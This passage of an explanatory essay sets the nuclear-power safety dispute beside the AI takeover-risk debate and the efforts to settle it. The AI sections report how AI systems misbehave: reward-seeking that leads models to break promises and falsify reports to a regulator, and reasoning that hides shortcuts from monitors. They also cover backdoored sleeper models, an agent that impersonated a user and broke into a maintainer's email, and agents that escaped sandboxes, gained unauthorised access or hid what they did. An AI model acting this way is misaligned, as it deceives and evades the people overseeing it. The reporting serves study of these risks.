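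Rasmussen studied only American water-cooled reactors. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design whose power could surge when its cooling water boiled away, and it had no full containment building. The 1986 accident is therefore weak evidence about his estimate. Fukushima is more relevant, because two of its melted reactors were the same basic type as Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, one of the two plants his team analysed in detail.

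Siu and colleagues object to all such global averages, which treat every plant as the same. A reactor's risk depends on its design, its site and the changes its owners have made since earlier accidents. American water-cooled reactors alone had one melt in about 3,840 reactor-years, which is so little evidence that any true rate between about one in 100,000 and one in 1,250 would fit it reasonably well. Rasmussen's figure is well inside that range. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the official number of Rasmussen's report and published two years after Three Mile Island, concluded that his core-melt figure could not be too low. There was even less operating experience then, so that conclusion was far too strong.

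### What small doses do

How many people a reactor meltdown kills depends heavily on what small doses of radiation do to large populations. At Chernobyl, about 30 workers and firefighters died within months. In 2005, United Nations agencies and the governments of the three worst-affected countries projected up to 4,000 cancer deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. That projection came from a model because doctors cannot tell which cancers radiation caused.

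The linear no-threshold model holds that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is:

extra risk = constant × dose

Under the linear no-threshold model, half the dose carries half the risk, and only a dose of zero carries none. The biological argument for it is that a single particle or ray can damage a cell's DNA, so twice as many do twice as much damage. Critics answer that cells repair most damage and that the body destroys many of the cells it cannot repair. If these defences deal with all the damage from small doses, radiation is harmless below some threshold. Some critics think small doses are beneficial because they stimulate the defences.

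Scientists measure radiation dose in millisieverts (mSv). The average person receives 2 or 3 mSv a year from natural radiation, and the US limits are 1 mSv a year for the public from nuclear plants and 50 mSv for workers. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies estimated that if 100 people each received 100 mSv, about one would develop cancer because of it, and 42 would develop cancer from other causes.

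This estimate helps explain why small doses are so hard to study. To have a good chance of telling a cancer rate of 43% from one of 42%, researchers would need about 38,000 people in each of two groups. At 10 mSv the model predicts 42.1% against 42%, and they would need nearly four million in each group. At 1 mSv they would need about 380 million. Even then, small differences in smoking or diet between the groups would hide the effect.

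The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom researchers have followed since 1950, provide much of the evidence for the model. But they received their dose in an instant, while plant workers receive theirs over decades, so David Richardson and colleagues (2023) studied about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, whose employers had recorded their doses from film badges and similar devices. The risk of dying of a solid cancer rose by 52% per gray (a gray is about 1,000 mSv for this kind of radiation), with a likely range of 27% to 77%. Among workers who had received less than 100 mSv in total, the increase per gray was, if anything, larger.

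The average worker in the study had received about 18 mSv, which implies that radiation raised the death rate from solid cancers by about 1%. That is roughly 250 of the 28,000 such deaths in the study. The researchers compared workers with one another, which avoids the problem that people with jobs are healthier than the general public. They had no direct records of smoking, but the result changed only modestly when they left out lung cancer.

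Other evidence is less clear. In parts of Kerala in southern India, the sand contains so much thorium that residents receive several times the usual natural dose. Studies there have not found more cancer, but they are too small to rule out the increase the model predicts. The French academies of science and medicine argued in 2005 that the model probably overstated the risk at low doses. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese goes further, arguing that geneticists established the model in the 1950s by misrepresenting the evidence. The concealed disagreements behind the 1956 Academy report give his historical claim some support, but they don't show whether the model is right, since most of the evidence for it came later. In 2018 the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements reviewed 29 studies of people and judged that most gave the model at least some support.

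Overall, the evidence favours a risk that rises roughly in proportion to dose for workers who receive tens of millisieverts. At 1 mSv a year, the limit for public exposure, that relationship is extrapolated from higher doses, and regulators have to choose how cautious to be. Too much caution also does harm. Japanese authorities have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath. Many of the dead were elderly people whose care broke down. By contrast, United Nations scientists do not expect to be able to detect any rise in cancer among the public there.

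### Endings in different countries

Economic problems, not accidents or radiation, started the American decline. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975. They stopped ordering in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The 1973 oil crisis had slowed the growth in demand for electricity, interest rates had risen, and plants already under construction were costing two or three times their budgets.

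Cost partly reflects the safety dispute, because safety rules and lawsuits slowed construction. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes to half-finished plants, and high interest rates made the delays expensive. Opponents could therefore win by delaying construction, without persuading anyone that reactors were dangerous. But engineering and management problems also raised costs, and those problems persisted long after the protests had faded. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, came into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget.

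This was closure by exhaustion. Huge crowds demonstrated after Three Mile Island, but the movement soon had few new plants to fight, and many activists turned to nuclear weapons. The closure was almost no evidence about whether reactors were safe, because American utilities would probably have stopped ordering them in the 1970s even if they had been perfectly safe. France knew about the same accident but kept building reactors, and by the 1990s it got about three-quarters of its electricity from them.

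Cost explains much less in Germany, where the plants were already built and mostly profitable. A strong protest movement grew there in the 1970s, and a government that included the Green party passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself within months of Fukushima. It shut eight reactors and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. The energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the final closures until April 2023.

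The government's Reactor Safety Commission reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected than Fukushima's against floods and loss of power. An ethics commission whose members included church leaders and the sociologist Ulrich Beck advised leaving nuclear power within a decade. Merkel argued that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the remaining risk. This was reasonable, because Fukushima showed that competent engineers could overlook a single event that disables several safety systems. But it was evidence about engineers' estimates in general, and gave little reason to think that German reactors had become more dangerous. The accident would probably not have closed them without the long antinuclear campaign beforehand, since most countries with reactors kept theirs.

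Lithuania's exit had a better factual basis. The country had two reactors of the Chernobyl type, and the European Union required it to close them as a condition of membership. It closed the second at the end of 2009. Lithuania would probably have kept reactors of a safer design. Italy had no reactors of that type, but it had closed its last ones by 1990 after a referendum prompted by the Chernobyl accident. WISE (2026), an anti-nuclear group, lists Taiwan as the latest country to give up nuclear power, in May 2025.

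Nuclear power has declined worldwide as a share of electricity, but not in total output. WISE, citing the annual World Nuclear Industry Status Report, puts that share at 9.0%, down from a peak of 17.5% in 1996. Reactors generated more electricity in 2025 than ever before, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IEA report describes nuclear growth and need for grid flexibility*. Nuclear output has grown slowly, while total demand for electricity has grown much faster.

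### The reopening since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed four orders on nuclear power. One set a goal of quadrupling American capacity, from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It directed the NRC to rewrite its rules, decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, and reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which the order described as lacking a "sound scientific basis". During a later lapse in federal funding, the NRC listed its work on this order among the activities that would continue alongside essential safety functions.

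Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law the same month. In August, nearly three-quarters of voters in a Taiwanese referendum backed restarting the last reactor, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The reversals have produced little electricity so far. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that 3 gigawatts of reactor capacity was retired in 2025, two-thirds of it in Belgium. It also reports that 94% of the reactors that countries began building over the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. German operators are dismantling their plants and have shown no interest in restarting them.

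Technology companies have provided much of the new demand, since the data centres that run AI need large amounts of power day and night. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google, Amazon and Meta also made nuclear deals. *Preface to World Nuclear Performance Report 2025* (2025), published by the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, lists data servers and AI among the new sources of demand.

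Safety evidence explains much less of the change. No power reactor has melted down since 2011, but this is limited evidence that reactors have become safer. If accidents had continued at the earlier rate of three in 14,500 reactor-years, there would still be about a 29% chance of having none in the roughly 6,000 reactor-years since. Siu and colleagues report that designers of new reactors calculate core-damage rates as low as one per 25 million reactor-years, but these figures come from event-tree models of possible accidents, not from operating experience.

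In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold model of the risk from small radiation doses. The largest study published between then and the president's order, a 2023 study of nuclear workers, supported the model. The order therefore cannot have been a response to stronger evidence for a threshold. It came from an administration that wanted more reactors built faster.

There are also reasons to reconsider nuclear power apart from new interests. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* estimates that reactors avoid about 1.25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the case for counting that benefit is much stronger than it was in 1979. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also showed Europeans the danger of depending on imported gas. Someone can sensibly change their mind about building reactors for these reasons without changing their estimate of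 how often reactors melt down. Public support seems to have grown too, as Pew found that 59% of Americans favoured more nuclear plants in 2025, up from 43% in 2020.

The reopening has also weakened the separation Congress made in 1974 between promoting nuclear power and regulating it. A 2024 law required the NRC to say in its mission statement that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power, and the 2025 order went further, blaming the agency for avoiding remote risks without regard to cost. Regulators should weigh costs, and some of the old rules may well be too strict. But the president called the dose model unsound before the NRC had done the review he ordered, so if the NRC loosens the limits as a result, that will be poor evidence that small doses are harmless.

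## The AI risk dispute: what is contested and what the evidence shows

Norman Rasmussen could estimate the chance of a reactor accident that had never happened because pumps, valves and generators had failed often enough for his team to count the failures. People who argue about an AI catastrophe can't do this, because nobody has yet built the systems that worry them most and most of the steps towards a disaster have no track record.

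The claim in dispute is that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. In a prominent version of this claim, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems that pursue goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would get no further than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require deaths, so his estimates aren't directly comparable with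 estimates of human extinction.

An AI takeover would require AI capabilities to grow greatly and training to produce goals that developers did not intend. Developers would also have to fail to detect or correct those goals, the system would have to be able to act on them against resistance, and institutions would have to respond too late. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that every such scenario is a long chain of ifs and fails if any link does. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five happening would be about 3%.

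That multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent, and here they aren't. Rapid growth in capabilities would make unwanted goals harder to detect, make a system harder to resist and leave institutions less time. It could affect several steps at once, as a flood can disable both a reactor's generators and its pumps. In the extreme case, if one cause settled all five steps, the chance would be 50%. Shermer is right that all five matter, but the length of the chain isn't a good reason to call the risk tiny.

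### The worried view and the "normal technology" view

In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the risk of a takeover within three years close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. These estimates are personal judgements and rest on different assumptions about what the companies do.

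Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, makes a more general argument. In *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) he points out that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, and that being intelligent is different from wanting what people want. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on modern AI, worries most about systems that pursue goals. In 2025 he founded an organisation to develop AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals. LeCun disagrees with them and has called talk of an existential threat "complete B.S."

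The alarm also comes from inside the companies. In September 2026, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Christiano then spoke of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

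The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They mean this as a description of AI now, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that we should not think of it as a separate, highly autonomous species. A normal technology can still transform the world, as electricity did.

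Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives an example: creating a better language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion tends to be slow because people have to change how they work and whom they trust. Narayanan and Kapoor classify most progress in generative AI so far as invention. In slides for a talk with the same title as their essay, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

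Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system gets power only when people give it money, access and authority, usually after it has earned trust on smaller jobs. A system that badly misread its instructions would probably fail at those jobs first. Developers can also limit a flawed system by restricting its permissions, monitoring it and requiring a person to approve important actions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades and, according to Aalborg University's summary for its students, think that existing institutions can keep people in control.

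### How fast capabilities will grow

Christiano thinks that AI systems may soon do much of the research that improves AI, and that progress could then accelerate into what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow experiments, regulation and old habits to hold back AI's effects even if the models keep improving.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that there was no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating parts of the work and people remained involved. This favours the sceptics for now, but a sudden change could still come later. A process that needs people at one step can only go as fast as they do, and may speed up a lot once it no longer needs them.

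Christiano's view would lose support if models became much more capable for several more years while research continued at about the same pace. The normal technology view would lose support if one company's progress became several times faster without a matching rise in computing power or staff. In a more specific prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections.

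Sceptics have a poor record on capabilities. In 2021 Yampolskiy listed objections to AI risk that were then common, including that AI could remain just a tool and that it could not generate novel plans. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events, how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave 8.6% on average and the superforecasters gave 2.3%, but AI reached that standard in July 2025.

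Also in 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. Sceptics cited it widely. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the design stopped working when METR tried to test tools from late 2025, because programmers dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. Their reluctance is only weak evidence that the newer tools made them faster, since programmers in the first trial also believed, mistakenly, that AI was speeding them up. Even so, the 2025 result does not show how current tools affect programmers' speed.

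Some alarmed and enthusiastic predictions have also failed. Much of the speculative writing of ten or fifteen years ago considered a superintelligence that would arrive without warning. Instead, as Planned Obsolescence points out, AI systems have grown stronger gradually over years, with thousands of public examples of misbehaviour to study. Debates over whether anyone would connect AI agents to the internet, or let them run without human supervision of each step, ended because companies did both. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within about five years. Nine years later, radiologists were still in short supply. On the whole, sceptics underestimated what models would be able to do, while some of the most impressed observers overestimated how quickly that ability would change the world. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's three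 stages would predict.

### Whether training produces unwanted goals

A "goal" here means a stable tendency to bring about some outcome, and doesn't imply that the system has feelings. The worry comes from how companies train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task, or it may learn to produce whatever the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers wanted, observing the model's behaviour isn't enough to tell which it has learned.

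Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a way to separate them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points in a training run that included no safety training. They further trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies could not simply imitate an example.

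The researchers then gave the copies a programming task in which each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. The researchers counted how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | After documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | After documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
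| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could finish only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

To check whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, the researchers also invented trivial preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and assigned them to the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. As training progressed, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences, while the balance among the other three changed much less. Better absorption would probably have affected all four.

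The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on tasks where cheating earned a high score. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

People already worried about AI can take the result to mean that the late model's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader, and that ordinary training had strengthened this dependence. Companies are also doing much more reinforcement learning than before. A sceptic can reply that these versions had no safety training and were not in use as products. The sceptic can also point to the 9% figure as a sign that a better grader produces better behaviour, which makes this look like an engineering problem, and can argue that a tendency to chase scores is very different from a plan to seize power.

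The sceptic's last point is the most important. The method cannot distinguish a model whose final goal is a high score from one that uses the score as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The researchers also acknowledge that they studied one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and that they had to adjust their method repeatedly, so a negative result in another model might only mean that the method had failed. Still, the study is good evidence that training can produce tendencies nobody intended. The dispute is now about whether such tendencies would ever become ambitious and long-lasting.

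A model that gave up a high score now to protect its influence later, across many unrelated tasks, would be strong evidence against the sceptics. The worried side would lose support if the gap between the two conditions shrank as companies did more reinforcement learning, including in tests that the models could not recognise as tests.

### Whether developers could detect and correct such goals

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check this text for signs of trouble, often by having another AI read it. This works only if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

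Google found out how easily that can break down. In October 2026, Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa presented the company's new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The accompanying safety report described a mistake in a small training run that was not part of any product. A penalty for shortcuts, ways of scoring well without properly doing the task, had also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

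Suppose the 26% rise was in the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, 11 were silent and 89 were not. By the end there were 126, of which 46 were silent and 80 were not, so the number of silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the model by the vocabulary of its reasoning would have recorded a large improvement while its behaviour was getting worse. In terms of the truth-tracking test, the "safe" reading had become more likely as the fault grew.

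Google also did a comparison run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

Both sides can use this result. The worried can say that a small mistake was enough to spoil one of the main safety tools, and that a company without a comparison run might never have noticed. Sceptics can say that Google did notice, measured the damage, found the cause and published it, as good engineers do with any new technology. They can add that training had changed which words the model produced, which did not require any intention to hide. Both readings are reasonable, but the second depends on developers continuing to look. On 2 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems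 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems were weakening, and that "alignment is not solved".

Researchers can also plant a fault in a model and see whether anyone can find or remove it. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In 2025 another Anthropic team gave a model a hidden objective and asked four groups to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which failed, had less access to the model and its training data. These experiments suggest that auditors with good access can detect a fault, but that correcting it is harder. However, the 2025 groups knew there might be something to find, and people had designed the faults in both experiments. The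 worried side's case would weaken if, as models became more capable, auditors repeatedly found faults that nobody had planted, and the sceptics' case would weaken if a serious fault passed every audit and came to light only through an accident.

### Whether a system could act against resistance

In Toronto, Christiano described a test by AISI in which an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The agent was running Anthropic's Claude. A maintainer of the software stood in the way. Field says that the agent then created a second agent, which posed as a user to make the request look reasonable, and that the first agent also broke into the maintainer's email.

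There have been other cases. The Decoder reports that in May 2026 METR published the first assessment of such behaviour across companies, using internal models and unpublished information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of the environments meant to contain them, some gained access rights they should not have had, and some made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

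These incidents are clear evidence against the old reassurance that AI would be just a tool, but much weaker evidence of a coming takeover. As far as anyone could tell, most of the agents were trying to finish a task, and people discovered what they had done. Taking over would mean keeping money, computers and influence for months while governments tried to take them back, and no agent has come close to showing it could. But METR could count only detected incidents, so we should expect its list to leave out the ones that agents successfully concealed.

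Hinton argues that the comparison with present systems is misleading, because supervising something much more intelligent would be like a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the supervisors will have other AI systems, locks, laws and the power to cut off access. This disagreement can be partly tested. An agent that kept itself running for weeks on computers outside its operator's control, despite a serious effort to remove it, would be strong evidence for the worried side. Repeated exercises in which ordinary security teams contained models much more skilled than themselves would support the sceptics.

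### Whether institutions would respond in time

Christiano thinks the companies' risk assessments and governance are too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. He also thinks weak security would make slowing down risky, because a system held back for safety reasons might leak or be stolen. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect what they have. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now."

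Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in existing institutions, partly because they expect those institutions to have decades to adapt. Each side's view of institutions therefore depends heavily on how fast it expects change to come. A regulator that takes five years to write a rule would be tolerable at the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but too slow to be useful at the pace Christiano expects.

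Planned Obsolescence takes a position between the two. The blog's essay on scientific consensus compares science to a court whose rules, meant to prevent abuse, also exclude some good evidence. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming human carbon dioxide would cause, and scientists took roughly eighty years to reach a consensus. Equally solid evidence on AI almost certainly won't exist in time. But the essay expresses hope that rapid AI progress will also produce evidence quickly, and that researchers could agree on enough to justify serious technical standards.

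METR's review gives grounds for both hope and fear about institutions. Four rival companies let outsiders examine their most capable internal models, and no law compelled the ozone or petrol industries to do the same in their early years. But the review was the first of its kind, and it appeared only after agents had been misbehaving inside the companies. The sceptics' confidence would be hard to defend if a company ignored a clear internal warning and then suffered the predicted harm. If companies repeatedly stopped or withdrew profitable systems because of a test result, that would weaken the case for Christiano's pessimism. Lawmakers, courts and the companies are now considering further controls.

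### How far apart the forecasts are

Three studies measured the disagreement before the recent wave of progress. In the largest, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in late 2023 who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

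The researchers' forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the gap of about seventy years suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams, and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. The arguments barely narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts. In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. They spent eight weeks reading, talking to experts and looking for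 events that would change their minds. The institute published the results in 2024.

| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 0.12% |
| Worried group, 2023 | The same | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will AI cause extinction or permanent loss of human power, at any time? | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |

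At the end of the 2023 exercise, the worried group's estimate of the risk was more than 150 times the sceptics'. The most useful question they found was whether, before 2030, independent testers would find an AI able to copy itself, get resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would lead to extinction or some other very bad outcome for humanity. This suggests that much of their disagreement was about how soon such an outcome might happen.

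In 2025 the institute checked the 2022 forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The most accurate short-term forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the others, so accuracy was no good reason to prefer either side's long-term figures. That year the institute also began polling a standing panel of several hundred experts. On average they gave a 23% chance to a rapid scenario by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, and 28% to a slow one, in which it is a useful assistant but little more.

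Opinion among researchers seems to have moved towards caution since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 survey, about 35% thought that slower progress would be better for humanity's future. The samples and questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. The surveys also do not show that researchers agree more closely about the probability of disaster, because someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may still want to slow down to avoid a small chance of a very large loss.

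Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. There is no set of similar past events for calculating a rate and no accepted theory for deriving one, so the numbers are only feelings stated precisely. The 150-fold gap considerably strengthens their argument. But their objection doesn't show that the risk is small, because it applies equally to the sceptics' 0.12%.

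Each side also suspects the other's motives. Yampolskiy thinks that many AI researchers and executives resist the idea of AI risk because their income depends on developing AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (oliviahelens), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes the popularity of their essay mainly to people wanting it to be true. Sceptics can answer that some people who worry about AI risk work for safety organisations that need a danger to study, and that talk of superintelligence makes a company's products sound powerful. These suspicions are reasons to give less weight to the number of people who hold either view, but they do not show which side is right.

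### What nobody can rehearse

The most important tests need a superintelligent system, which does not yet exist. Yampolskiy, who is firmly on the worried side, concedes this. He calls people who deny the harms of existing AI "deniers", but accepts "skeptics" as a fair name for those who doubt the danger of superintelligence, because nobody can yet test such a system for safety. Researchers can study weaker models and extrapolate, but how far the results extrapolate is also disputed.

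Good behaviour in a test might reveal little, even with a more capable system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with the goals its developers intended passes an honesty test 99% of the time, and that a reward-seeking model passes it 98% of the time because honesty earns a high score. A pass is only about 1.01 times as likely from the first model, so it is almost no evidence of which one the developers have. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by changing what the model had learned about the grader. They doubt their method will keep working, since a more capable model might detect the planted beliefs and avoid revealing its preferences. They also show examples of models that recognised a simpler version of the test, in which the prompt stated the grader's preference, and chose the answer that would look good.

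The most important situation to test is one in which an AI system could take over and no one could stop it. Developers can simulate this, for instance by leading a model to believe that nobody is watching, but a capable model may recognise the simulation. They cannot safely create the real situation, because a failed test would mean an actual takeover. Biologists have much the same problem in finding out how dangerous a living mirror bacterium would be.

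Christiano's forecast can be tested by waiting, though slowly. An observer who starts out thinking that a 10% yearly risk of a takeover and no risk are equally likely should still put 47% on the first view after a year without a takeover. His three-year figure of 50% is a stronger prediction. An observer evenly split between that figure and no risk should put 33% on it after three years without a takeover. But the 50% applies only if AI companies take no proactive steps. If they do take some and no takeover happens, people worried about AI can credit the precautions, and sceptics can say that there was never much danger.

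## What could end the AI risk dispute

Waiting could test Christiano's forecast, but public disputes often end before the evidence is available. The AI dispute could end because experts agree, governments adopt rules, people lose interest or AI companies gain control of the issue. A visible accident could speed up any of these. They differ in how much the outcome would depend on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

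### Consensus through expert panels

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to an official statement of what experts think. It grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and about thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writing team decide what goes in. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, each with about a hundred contributors.

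The International AI Safety Report describes the range of expert opinion rather than putting disagreements to a vote or seeking a single estimate. On loss of control, the 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought its severity deserved attention. This is more honest than the 1956 radiation report, which hid its drafters' disagreements. But describing a disagreement can't end it, and at most a new edition can show whether the range has narrowed since the last one.

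Sceptics can object that the chair is one of the best-known people worried about AI risk. The nominated advisers partly offset this, since many of their governments want to attract AI investment. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, did not endorse the 2026 edition.

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed forty members from an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must publish a yearly summary of the evidence without recommending policies. The resolution that created it is much more specific about who may sit on the panel than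 about how members should record dissent.

The UN panel's limits on nationality and employer partly meet Miller's condition that the people who agree be socially diverse. They also make it likely that many members have never worked on a frontier model, so the panel is a poor match for Collins's core set.

Both panels summarise published research and run no tests of their own. If companies did not publish their most worrying results, each panel would write much the same report whether or not the danger was real.

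The White House's new Super Intelligence Force used its first meeting, in October, to commission a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). A government task force could see classified evidence that the international panels can't, but it answers to a president who has opposed regulation.

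### Three bills in Congress

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, though none was close to becoming law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table relies mainly on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

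| Bill | Who would test the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set binding safety standards, make developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
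| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |

Each bill would therefore produce some new evidence as well as a rule. The SAFE AI Act would produce the most, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because the acceleration that Christiano fears would begin inside a company, possibly months before any customer saw the systems. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would also require companies to report incidents.

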